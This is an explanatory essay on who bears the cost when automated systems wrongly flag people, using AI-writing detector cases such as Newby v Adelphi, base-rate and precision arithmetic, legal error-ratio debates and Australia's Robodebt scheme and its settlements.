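# Who pays when automated systems wrongly flag a person's conduct

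## What does it mean to be wrongly flagged, and who can bear the cost?

Benefit offices compare claims with tax records to find fraud, universities run essays through detectors of machine-written text, and online platforms scan photos for images of child abuse. Every automated system of this kind sometimes flags someone who has done nothing wrong. That person may lose money, an account or a place on a course, and may need months to get it back. Someone else chose the system, and a third party may have built and sold it. Who should bear the loss is a question of fairness and law, but in practice it often falls on the person who had the least say in the matter.

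### From a flag to a remedy

Orion Newby, a student with autism, was in his first semester at Adelphi University in New York when his history professor accused him of using artificial intelligence (AI) to write an essay. According to the judge who later heard his case (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*), Newby submitted the essay on November 7, 2024, after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme for students with disabilities. Ten days later the professor gave it zero. He also ran it through Turnitin, a commercial service that checks student work for copying and, since 2023, for signs of AI writing. Turnitin's detector returned a score of 100%.

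Besides citing the score, the professor wrote that the essay lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion", Newsday reported. He and Newby met on November 20, and the professor left believing that Newby had admitted to using Grammarly, a writing program with AI features. Newby says he had mentioned grammatical help from a tutor. The professor reported him to the university's academic integrity officer the same day. Newby replied in writing that he had not used AI, and cited two other detectors that put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

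On December 3 the officer notified Newby that he had been found responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or face a block on his registration. The penalty was light, but the family fought it because a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. The professor seems to have been surprised. He wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that its system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and found it good enough.

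Newby sued in July 2025, and on January 28, 2026 Justice Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She held that the professor's email undercut the accusation. The university had also denied Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its rules, and the officer had ignored the two contrary detector results. In her view, an appeal to the person who had made the first decision was not a real appeal.

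Newby waited fourteen months between the flag and the remedy. He had asked for his tuition and costs, but the judge ordered no payment, and his mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on the case. The judge also did not decide who wrote the essay. She did not have to, because a New York court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university acted rationally and followed its own rules. Innocence is clearer in the case of a nursing student called Madeleine. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reported that Australian Catholic University accused her of using AI, investigated for six months and then cleared her.

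A remedy need not involve a court. In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA) hears students' complaints free of charge, and students do not need a lawyer. One case summarised in its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) began with a high Turnitin score on an international student's assignment. The student had to defend the work in an oral examination. A misconduct panel then found both unacknowledged AI use and collusion with another person. It made the student retake the module and cut the overall degree mark by 10%, and the institution dismissed an appeal. The OIA let the collusion finding stand. On AI, it concluded that the institution had not shown what evidence persuaded the panel, and that the panel had relied on an admission that does not appear in the transcript. The student had spoken of using Google to find synonyms. The OIA recommended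 that the institution consider the allegations afresh, which did not clear the student.

### Errors and thresholds

A flag is an automated output indicating that a person has probably done something forbidden. The operator is the body that uses the system on people, as Adelphi did. The vendor is the company that builds the system or sells it to the operator, which was Turnitin in Adelphi's case. A platform that scans its users' photos with its own software is both operator and vendor. A person is wrongly flagged when the system flags them for something they did not do, and this error is called a false positive. A false negative is a failure to flag someone who did do the forbidden thing.

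The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the system flags or the operator acts. *Using the AI Writing Report*, Turnitin's guide for teachers, describes one such threshold. The report shows an asterisk instead of a number for scores from 1% to 19%, because the company's tests found more false positives in that range. The percentage is the share of the essay's prose that the detector classes as likely to be AI-written, so a score of 100% means that the detector marked the whole text, not that the student is certain to have cheated. The operator may define its own threshold differently. The conduct code that Marber applied to Adelphi required a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that guilt must be more likely than not, and the share of an essay that a detector has marked does not show whether that standard is met.

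Raising a given system's threshold for flagging people spares more of the innocent but lets more of the guilty through. If few of the people screened are guilty, most flags can be wrong even when the system rarely flags an innocent person. Screening is meant to protect the people whom missed cases hurt. When a platform misses a photo of abuse, a child may go on living with the abuser while the picture circulates. Undetected benefit fraud takes money from taxpayers and sometimes from other claimants. When cheating goes undetected, honest students compete for grades with students who cheat, and a patient may one day depend on a nurse who never learned the material. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that one can seldom be certain that a person has used AI, but also that it would be "very counterproductive" if students came to think they could get top grades that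 way and never face consequences. He is right on both counts. Even when screening is worthwhile, someone still has to decide who should pay for its mistakes.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply a fixed rule to records, comparing two sets of data about the same person and flagging any discrepancy. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, raised unlawful debts by treating a person's yearly income as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts. Britain's tax authority later stopped child benefit for families whose travel records wrongly suggested that they had moved abroad. Such a rule gives the same result every time, and anyone who knows it can check the calculation. It goes wrong when the data are wrong or when it rests on an assumption that isn't true of the person.

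Some systems flag files by comparing them with a list of known ones. To find images of child abuse, a platform's software reduces each uploaded photo to a short code and looks for that code among the codes of images that people have already identified as abuse. Each flag identifies a particular image on the list. A family's new photo is not on the list, so false positives usually occur because someone listed an image by mistake or because two different pictures have nearly the same code. Turnitin's older check for copying is similar, since it also compares a file with existing ones.

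A trained classifier is built from examples and doesn't need a list to check items against. Its developers give it many samples of, say, human and machine writing, adjust it until it separates them well, and then use it to score new items. It can therefore catch things nobody has seen before, but it can also flag an innocent person whose conduct resembles the guilty examples. AI-writing detectors, which universities have used as grounds for accusing students, are classifiers. So is the software that looks for new abuse images, which led Google to report fathers who had photographed a sick child for a doctor. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model on childcare benefit claims during the years when it wrongly labelled parents as fraudsters.

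A flag is harder to contest when it rests on a score than when it rests on a match. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), in which a working group at the Canadian university told staff to avoid AI detectors, explains that a plagiarism match leads to a specific document that teacher and student can both read, whereas an AI score "points to nothing checkable". A student flagged by a score can only offer other evidence, such as drafts and notes, and hope that someone looks at it.

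A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that an operator asks to decide whether a person broke a rule. The operator gives it the messages, images or records in the case, along with the rule in ordinary words, and it returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It can take into account context that no fixed rule covers, for instance that a parent sent a photo to a clinic. Its reasons also give the flagged person something to answer, which a bare score does not. But the written reasons may not match whatever in the model produced the verdict, so rebutting them may not rebut the verdict. The threshold for flagging someone is also harder to find, because often nobody has set it as a number, and it depends on the wording of the instructions and on the model's training.

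### What a wrong flag costs

Money is the easiest cost to count: a benefit that stops, a debt that the person never owed, the fee for repeating a course, a lawyer's bill. Time is harder to price. Students at Australian Catholic University told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence, an arrangement known as a reversed burden of proof. Integrity officers asked them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. One paramedic student produced dozens of pages of evidence against a single detector report that marked 84% of an essay as AI-written. (The university says that it dismissed at once any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Documents that the reporters obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the report alone.)

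Much of the damage happens before anyone reaches a decision. Madeleine was applying for graduate nursing jobs while her university investigated her, and her transcript read "results withheld". She got none of the jobs and believes the transcript was part of the reason. She cannot prove it, and neither could most people in her position, which is one reason such losses are so hard to recover. When a platform closes an account on suspicion, the owner immediately loses access to years of email and family photos. Some flags also lead to police visiting a person's home. Newby had no such visit, but he told Newsday that he at first thought he would be arrested. An accusation alone can also damage a person's reputation, whatever the outcome.

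Limited direct evidence suggests that being accused harms people's health. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey of 771 students by researchers at the University of Technology Sydney and the University of Western Australia. Of the 22 who had faced a formal misconduct investigation, more than half reported extremely severe anxiety during it, at a level found in the top 2% of the general population, and half reported severe symptoms of depression. Only three were in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress. The sample is tiny, the students were recalling how they had felt, and the group includes both guilty and innocent students. The researchers are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause, which is plausible, but they had no measurements from before the accusations. Students also reported more distress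 when procedures dragged on. If the investigation itself does the harm, clearing someone afterwards undoes little of it. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported more severe harm from Robodebt, which it said left people in extreme debt, hungry or dead by suicide.

### Who might pay

The flagged person bears the loss until someone else takes it on. The operator is the obvious party to do so, because it chose both to screen and to act on the result. This does happen. OIA's *Case Summaries* include a misconduct case, unconnected with AI detectors, in which untrained investigators surprised a student with a mock exam, and the OIA recommended an apology and £6,000.

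The vendor usually distances itself from the decision to penalize someone. Turnitin warns in its guide against treating its detector's output as the "sole basis for adverse actions" and leaves the decision to human judgment. Adelphi told the court that the professor had relied on his own experience as well as on a detector, which the university called "reliable, accurate and an important tool". Given these positions, both the company and the university could easily conclude that a wrong flag is not their responsibility.

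When a government pays for wrong flags, the money comes from taxpayers, including some it wrongly flagged. A university or a platform can pass its costs on to students or customers. Each person then pays little, which is an advantage if the public wanted the screening. The main practical argument for making operators pay is that an operator that bears none of the cost of false positives has little financial reason to raise its threshold or hire competent reviewers. Passing the cost on weakens this argument, because a bill that goes straight to taxpayers may not give the operator that reason. But an operator that paid for every wrong flag and for no missed case would be tempted to stop screening, which would harm the people the screening protects.

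A refund returns money wrongly taken or withheld, while compensation pays for further harm, such as illness or a lost job. Newby got a clean record but neither kind of payment. In Robodebt, refunds and compensation came years apart. Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, described the first class-action settlement as interest and repayments of wrongly raised debts, and the second as compensation for the harm the scheme had caused. Her statement also calls the first settlement "compensation", which is generous, since returning people's own money with interest makes up for little beyond the delay. *New robodebt class action settlement*, from the welfare agency Services Australia, distinguishes the new money from the debts that the government had already refunded or reduced to zero.

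An operator can calculate refunds from its own accounts, which show what it took and from whom. Compensation for people who fell ill or went without food tends to depend on them coming forward, because the accounts do not show who they are. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of March 6, 2026 for Robodebt's victims to register, after which they would have no right to claim compensation.

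## Why can an accurate detector accuse mostly innocent people?

The chance that a flag is correct depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of the screened people or items that are guilty. The detection rate is the share of the guilty that a system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of the innocent that it flags. Someone judging a flagged person also needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. A detector's test results alone are not enough to determine its precision, because precision changes with the population.

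### Precision and the base rate

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Out of everyone screened, the system rightly flags a share bd and wrongly flags a share (1 − b)f, so

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays, 10% of which were written by a machine. Its detector catches 85% of the machine-written essays and flags 1% of the honest ones. It rightly flags 850 essays and wrongly flags 90, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 90%. Now suppose a platform screens a million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 belongs to a guilty person. Its detector catches 90% of the guilty and flags only 0.1% of the innocent. It rightly flags 90 accounts and wrongly flags about 1,000, so its precision is about 8%, and about eleven in twelve flagged people have done nothing wrong.

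The platform has the better detector on both measures. It classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right for 99.99%. Catching every guilty user would add only ten correct flags. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for even half the flags to be correct.

The same result is easier to see in odds:

odds that a flagged person is guilty = (d / f) × (b / (1 − b))

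Statisticians call d/f the likelihood ratio. It is 85 for the university's detector and 900 for the platform's, but the platform starts with odds of guilt of only 1 to 9,999, so most of the people it flags are still innocent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the usual mistake, which is to infer from a tiny false positive rate or a large likelihood ratio that most flags must be right. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. The same problem occurs in medicine. In an example from *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022), a paper on investigating suspected medical misconduct, a disease test has a likelihood ratio of 90, but a person who tests positive is still over 11 times more likely to be well than ill.

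Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore also depends on how much of the writing being checked is machine-written. If a machine wrote only 1% of the university's essays, the same software would produce 85 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. If a vendor tested it on half human and half machine writing, nearly 99% of the flags would be correct.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compared two imaginary groups of 10,000 people taking a lie detector test, which it assumed was more accurate than any polygraph in the field. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 2% and 17% of those who failed were innocent, depending on the threshold for failing. In a group of security employees that included ten spies, between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed were innocent. The council warned against taking the exact figures literally,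 because they came from a simplified model of the test, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold. It found that the base rate, meaning the share of guilty people in the group, mattered more than the threshold or the test's accuracy. It concluded that a test good enough for investigating a known crime may still be a bad way to screen a workforce.

Checking only essays that teachers already find suspicious raises the base rate, which makes a flag more likely to be correct, provided that the suspicion and the detector's score rest on different evidence. If unusually smooth prose both makes the teacher suspicious and triggers the detector, a university that treats the flag as separate confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

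Published accuracy figures often don't show how many flags are wrong. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which studies "high-risk" flags for violence, the main validation studies of pretrial risk tools typically report how well the scores rank people. They rarely report precision, the share of flags that are correct, at the thresholds courts use. A tool can rank people well even when most of its flags are wrong.

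### Screening the same people again

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, an honest student who hands in 40 essays over a degree has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of being wrongly flagged at least once.

A person who is wrongly flagged once is more likely to be wrongly flagged again. An AI-text detector responds to features of the text, and a student whose style resembles machine writing in October will probably write much the same way in March. Similarly, two government records that list different addresses for a person will still conflict at every check until someone corrects them.

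If 1,000 honest students each submit 40 essays, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 400 wrong flags. With independent errors, about 331 students would receive at least one. If instead the detector wrongly flags 15% of essays by 50 of the students because of their writing style, and about 0.26% of everyone else's, the overall false positive rate is still 1% and there are still about 400 wrong flags. But only about 145 students would receive any, and the 50 would receive about 300 of the flags, an average of six each.

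An average false positive rate does not show this. It matters because institutions punish repeat findings more severely. At Adelphi, a second finding could have led to Newby's suspension or expulsion. A panel may also treat a second flag as confirmation of the first. If errors were independent, a detector would wrongly flag both of two given essays by an honest student only once in 10,000 times, so two flags would be strong evidence. For one of the 50 students, it would wrongly flag both about once in 44 times. A second opinion from another institution that uses the same detector has the same weakness.

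Some people are also flagged more often because they are watched more closely. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* cites earlier work showing that predictive policing trained on arrest data reproduces over-policing, and adds that unequal surveillance can lower the best precision any classifier could achieve from the data. This is probably because closely watched people acquire records for conduct that goes unrecorded in others, which makes a record less useful for telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

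### When acting on a flag pays

Whether 90% precision is good enough to act on depends on what is at stake. Let catching a guilty person be worth B. Let a wrong flag that the operator acts on cost C in total, counting everyone's losses, and let the operator bear a share s of that cost. If the probability of guilt is p, acting brings the operator an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)sC. Acting pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)sC, which rearranges to

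p > sC / (B + sC)

Suppose a correct flag does 1 unit of good (B = 1) and a wrong flag does 20 units of harm (C = 20). The operator's threshold for flagging someone then depends on how much of that harm it pays for.

| Share of the cost the operator bears | Probability of guilt above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% |

If the university punishes every student behind the 940 flagged essays, the benefit is 850 and the harm is 20 for each of the 90 innocent students, or 1,800 in total, so people as a whole are 950 worse off. If the university bears 5% of the harm, its share is 90, and by its own accounts it is 760 better off. This can happen even if everyone at the university cares about the students and does the arithmetic correctly.

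When s is 100%, the formula is the one legal scholar John Kaplan proposed for verdicts in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives it as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. The effect of s closely parallels a point in Posner's *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973). Posner argued that a company deciding how much safety equipment to buy multiplies the full cost of the accidents it causes by the probability that a court will make it pay, and so buys too little.

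Posner added that when injurers don't have to pay, their victims have more reason to protect themselves, and that this is a gain only if the victims can prevent the harm more cheaply than the injurers can. Some wrongly flagged people can easily protect themselves, for instance by saving drafts of an essay. A person flagged because an agency's formula doesn't fit the way they are paid has no comparable precaution.

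C also depends on what the operator does. Glancing at a file may do the flagged person no harm, while closing an account or stopping a benefit may do a great deal. A flag with 8% precision can justify the glance but fall far short of justifying the closure. B also varies. If stopping a child's abuse does ten times as much good as a wrong flag does harm, the threshold is 9% even for an operator that bears all of that harm.

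Penalties for missed cases, however, push operators to flag more cases. Banks face fines if they fail to report money laundering, and Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that excessive fines lead them to also report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes each report less informative. The evidence is mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections increased reporting, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This shows that pressure to report need not produce only uninformative reports, though it does not refute Takáts, because an inspection is not a fine.

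### What the formula leaves out

Posner wanted legal procedure to minimise the sum of error costs and direct costs, such as lawyers' and witnesses' time. By that standard, a hearing is worth holding if it prevents more harm from error than it costs. The platform in the example would have to pay for about twelve investigations to find each guilty user, and it might prefer to skip them and close all the flagged accounts.

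The formula also takes people's behaviour as given. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects to proof standards like this because the amount of evidence a legal system requires changes what people do. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages innocent ones, which he calls chilling. A student might give up a legitimate spelling tool, or a parent might not photograph a rash for a doctor. Kaplow shows that the best threshold could be well above or well below the usual legal standards, and that a stricter one can increase the number of mistaken findings. If stricter proof weakens deterrence, more people do harm, investigators open more cases, and more innocent people come under suspicion. He concedes that the data needed to set the best threshold are not readily available.

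Wrong flags can also weaken deterrence, because people have less reason to be honest if they may be punished anyway. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) uses an economic model to show that an extra wrongful conviction weakens deterrence more than an extra wrongful acquittal when the gains from crime are monetary and people dislike risk. But a screen can deter without flagging many people. The National Research Council thought that a polygraph programme with a very lenient threshold might still discourage spies, as long as they did not know how lenient it was.

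### Ten guilty persons

The figure of 20 for C was an assumption, and people have argued for centuries about what it should be. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better "that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a half-comic history of the maxim, lists many other numbers, including five from the judge Matthew Hale, twenty from the chief justice John Fortescue, a hundred from Benjamin Franklin and a thousand from the medieval philosopher Maimonides. If we treat these numbers as ratios of C to B and the operator bears the full cost, the thresholds range from 83% for Hale to 99.9% for Maimonides, with Blackstone's at 91%.

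Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, tries to derive the ratio from the punishment. He treats the harm of a wrongful acquittal as fixed, while the harm of a wrongful conviction rises as the punishment gets more severe. On an illustrative scale, a wrongful conviction that leads to thirty years in prison is ten times as harmful as a wrongful acquittal. The ratio is lower for lighter punishments, but never below one. If he is right, a university needs stronger proof to expel a student than to send one to a workshop.

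DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that convicting only at 91% certainty can yield any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not just Blackstone's ten to one. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart from the innocent. People often overlook this and misread Blackstone's ratio as a forecast of the errors a threshold will produce. The invented detectors also have very different error ratios. If the operators acted on every flag, the university would miss 150 machine-written essays and wrongly accuse the writers of 90 human-written ones. The platform would miss 10 guilty users and punish about 1,000 innocent ones, which is the reverse of Franklin's ratio.

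Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that writers competed for applause by raising the number of guilty people they would free to spare one innocent person, and that the logical end was never to punish anyone. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Volokh also quotes, objected that "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing". Kaplow similarly argues that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse, as well as wrongful convictions. He observes that no doctor would decide on surgery by a fixed ratio of untreated patients to needless operations.

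The most ambitious modern attack on the principle is Epps's *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). Epps argues that the principle made sense when many crimes were punishable only by death, and that its defenders now look at errors case by case and ignore its effects on the whole system. He thinks these effects make the principle less useful to innocent defendants than people assume and might even leave them worse off, though he admits that their size is uncertain. Johnson's *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* (2016) disputes his assumptions and defends the principle as a protection of equality.

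Epps has a point about penalties, since a warning letter does less harm than a hanging, but his argument doesn't justify a ratio of one, which many operators use in practice. A university that punishes on a preponderance of the evidence, as Adelphi's code allowed, treats punishing an honest student as no worse than missing a cheat. The usual defence of that standard comes from civil lawsuits. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, somebody has to bear the loss after an accident, and if the defendant doesn't pay, the victim bears it. A misconduct charge is more like a criminal case, where the court can decide to punish nobody. A disputed benefit overpayment falls in between, because if the debt is real, taxpayers have lost the money.

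### Errors that nobody counts

To apply any of this, an operator has to know how often its flags are wrong, which it may not be able to learn from its ordinary records. Suppose it flags 1,000 people, 50 appeal, and 40 win because they were innocent. It can truthfully report that it overturned 4% of its flags. But unless it examines the other 950 cases, it can't know whether those people were guilty, or were innocent but missed the letter, could not afford help, or decided that a light penalty was not worth fighting. Its precision could be anywhere from near zero to 96%.

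The operator must also check some of the people whom the system never flagged or whom the operator cleared. Otherwise, it can't determine the detection rate or the base rate, nor can it calculate the false positive rate, which requires knowing how many people are innocent. Research on criminal justice has a similar gap. *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* (Laudan, 2015) found more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions but virtually no well-designed studies of how often courts acquit the guilty.

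Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, points out that the usual estimates of false convictions are minimums, and describes another way to find a lower limit. In a British study, "shadow" juries sat through real criminal trials and reached their own verdicts, which differed from the real jury's in 7 of 28 usable cases. One of the two juries must have been wrong each time, so at least 7 of the 56 verdicts, or one in eight, were wrong. An operator could use the same method by having two reviewers independently judge the same sample of files, although this would miss cases where both made the same mistake.

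The platform would learn more by checking a random sample of flags against independent evidence, which need not be expensive. If it investigated 100 of its 1,090 flagged accounts, it would expect to find about 92 innocent people, enough to show that most of its flags were wrong. Finding the guilty users it missed is much harder. Only ten remain among nearly a million unflagged accounts, so a random check of 10,000 would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one.

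## What did Robodebt do, and who paid for it?

Robodebt was bound to accuse innocent people because its arithmetic was wrong. From July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, Australia's benefits office, with the income on their tax records. A person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods, typically a year. The government therefore assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, a method known as income averaging.

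### Income averaging

Suppose a woman earns A$20,000 in the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, earns nothing in them, and truthfully reports nothing. Suppose also that the rules, simplified here, let a claimant earn A$150 a fortnight freely and then remove 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Averaging spreads her A$20,000 over all 26 fortnights, which makes about A$769 each. She now appears to have hidden A$769 in every fortnight on benefit, and her supposed overpayment is

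13 × 0.5 × (A$769 − A$150) ≈ A$4,000

She owes none of it.

A man might really earn A$769 every fortnight, claim benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hide his wages. His overpayment would also be about A$4,000, but it would be real. The two people would have the same total on their tax records and the same reports on their benefit files, so the calculation would give the same result for both. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which one cheated.

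Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their work has stopped or is irregular. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), which approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, held that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. The calculation followed a fixed rule and used no artificial intelligence.

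### The checks that automation removed

Officials had used tax records before Robodebt, but mainly as a reason to investigate a case. They did about 20,000 manual reviews a year, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's extract from the later public inquiry. Officers contacted the claimant and required pay details from employers. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed, according to the inquiry's list of changes, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. It gave claimants an income figure and a period that might not match the dates they had worked, and left them to supply the details.

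If a claimant failed to explain the discrepancy, the department decided that the claimant owed the money. The government then collected it in ways that included cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, the judgment that approved the second settlement.

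This reversed the burden of proof, and people often needed old records to meet it. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, the scheme covered overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job five years earlier. In 2016, Parliament also removed a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from replying. Markers on their files should have excluded them or got them extra help, but staff applied them inconsistently and many lapsed.

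Automation shifted the work of checking from the department to claimants. The department's officers had legal powers to demand payroll records from an employer, but claimants could only ask their former employers, which might have closed. The department treated claimants who couldn't find the records the same way as those who had lied.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money, occasionally more than the government had already taken, as the department found when it recalculated some debts from payslips or bank statements. The debts based on averaging were unlawful even when the person had been overpaid, because averaging alone could not establish a debt. Nobody knows how many of the 433,000 owed nothing, because the government eventually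 cancelled these debts without working out what each person had owed.

### What the government knew

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave the first legal warning in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that benefit law required using actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser at the department warned that an averaged debt might also be wrong. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, nevertheless put the idea to ministers in February 2015, though its paper mentioned the advice that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the paper on February 20.

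By March 3 the warning had disappeared. The draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would not change. It did not mention averaging. The public inquiry, in passages that Beach quotes, called the claim about assessing income false. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

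Claimants then began to win appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended publishing important first-level rulings on benefits and making sure that senior officials see them. This suggests that a claimant could win without the next claimant or the head of the department hearing about it.

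The inquiry concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt in early 2017, when its problems were widely known, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the inquiry called an abuse of power. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, and the inquiry found that officials had used deception to obtain a favourable outcome.

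Lawyers filed a class action on November 19, 2019. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government announced that month that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* reports that in May 2020 the government conceded that averaging was "not sufficient under law" and promised to refund every debt based wholly or partly on it. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June.

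### The Royal Commission and the defence

The government elected in 2022 set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, led by Catherine Holmes. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard evidence that the scheme was a factor in at least three suicides. The Australian magazine Eureka Street quotes Holmes as "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", though she accepted that nobody could reliably count them.

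Morrison (2026) rejects the findings about him in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, arguing that averaging was a longstanding practice and that he did not mislead Cabinet. The first point is partly right, since officials had used averaging before. But the commission answered that they had never used it as the main basis for raising debts against hundreds of thousands of people, and long use does not make a practice lawful.

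On the second point, the commission accepted that the proposal's wording would have hidden the use of averaging from most readers. But it found that Morrison knew the plan depended on averaging and had recently been told that the law would need to change. When that advice disappeared, he "chose not to inquire", and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption investigation that reported in 2026 was more favourable to him. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

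A simpler defence of the scheme's purpose is that some people had been overpaid and taxpayers had an interest in getting the money back. That justifies checking, including by automated data-matching, but it doesn't justify skipping the check. A summary of the inquiry, written by DFAT, the foreign affairs department, also records evidence that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule.

### Where the money went

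Separate amounts for what Robodebt cost are more informative than the single large figure that news reports often give. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of all the cancelled debts and both settlements. If the figure was calculated that way, it includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected and had no right to.

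| Item | Amount | What it did for claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Debts cancelled before collection | About A$1.01 billion | Ended a demand, but paid nothing |
| Refunds | About A$751 million | Returned their own money |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | A$112 million | Paid them for the delay, after A$8.4 million in legal costs |
| Second settlement, approved in 2026 | A$475 million | Compensates them for further harm, after a payment to the funder |
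| Legal costs of the second settlement | A$13.5 million | Paid for the lawsuit |
| Running the second settlement | Up to A$60 million | Pays for assessing their claims |

The government did not promise refunds until 2020. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. By June 2021, when the court approved the first settlement, the government had repaid A$707.9 million.

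The first settlement mostly covered interest on that money. After legal costs, it left an average of about A$260 for each of 394,000 people. Payments were often much smaller. Field reports in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and one in four got less than A$50. Another 202,000 people in the class action got nothing, mainly because the department had calculated their debts from their real earnings. The judge thought claims for distress were weak. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

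The Royal Commission changed that by publishing thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To win such a claim, a victim must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or recklessly ignored the likely harm. In 2024, two claimants sought to appeal against the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to a second one without admitting liability. The extra A$475 million therefore depended largely on evidence of what officials had known. That evidence came from a public inquiry with a budget of about A$30 million, and few wrongly flagged people can count on such an inquiry.

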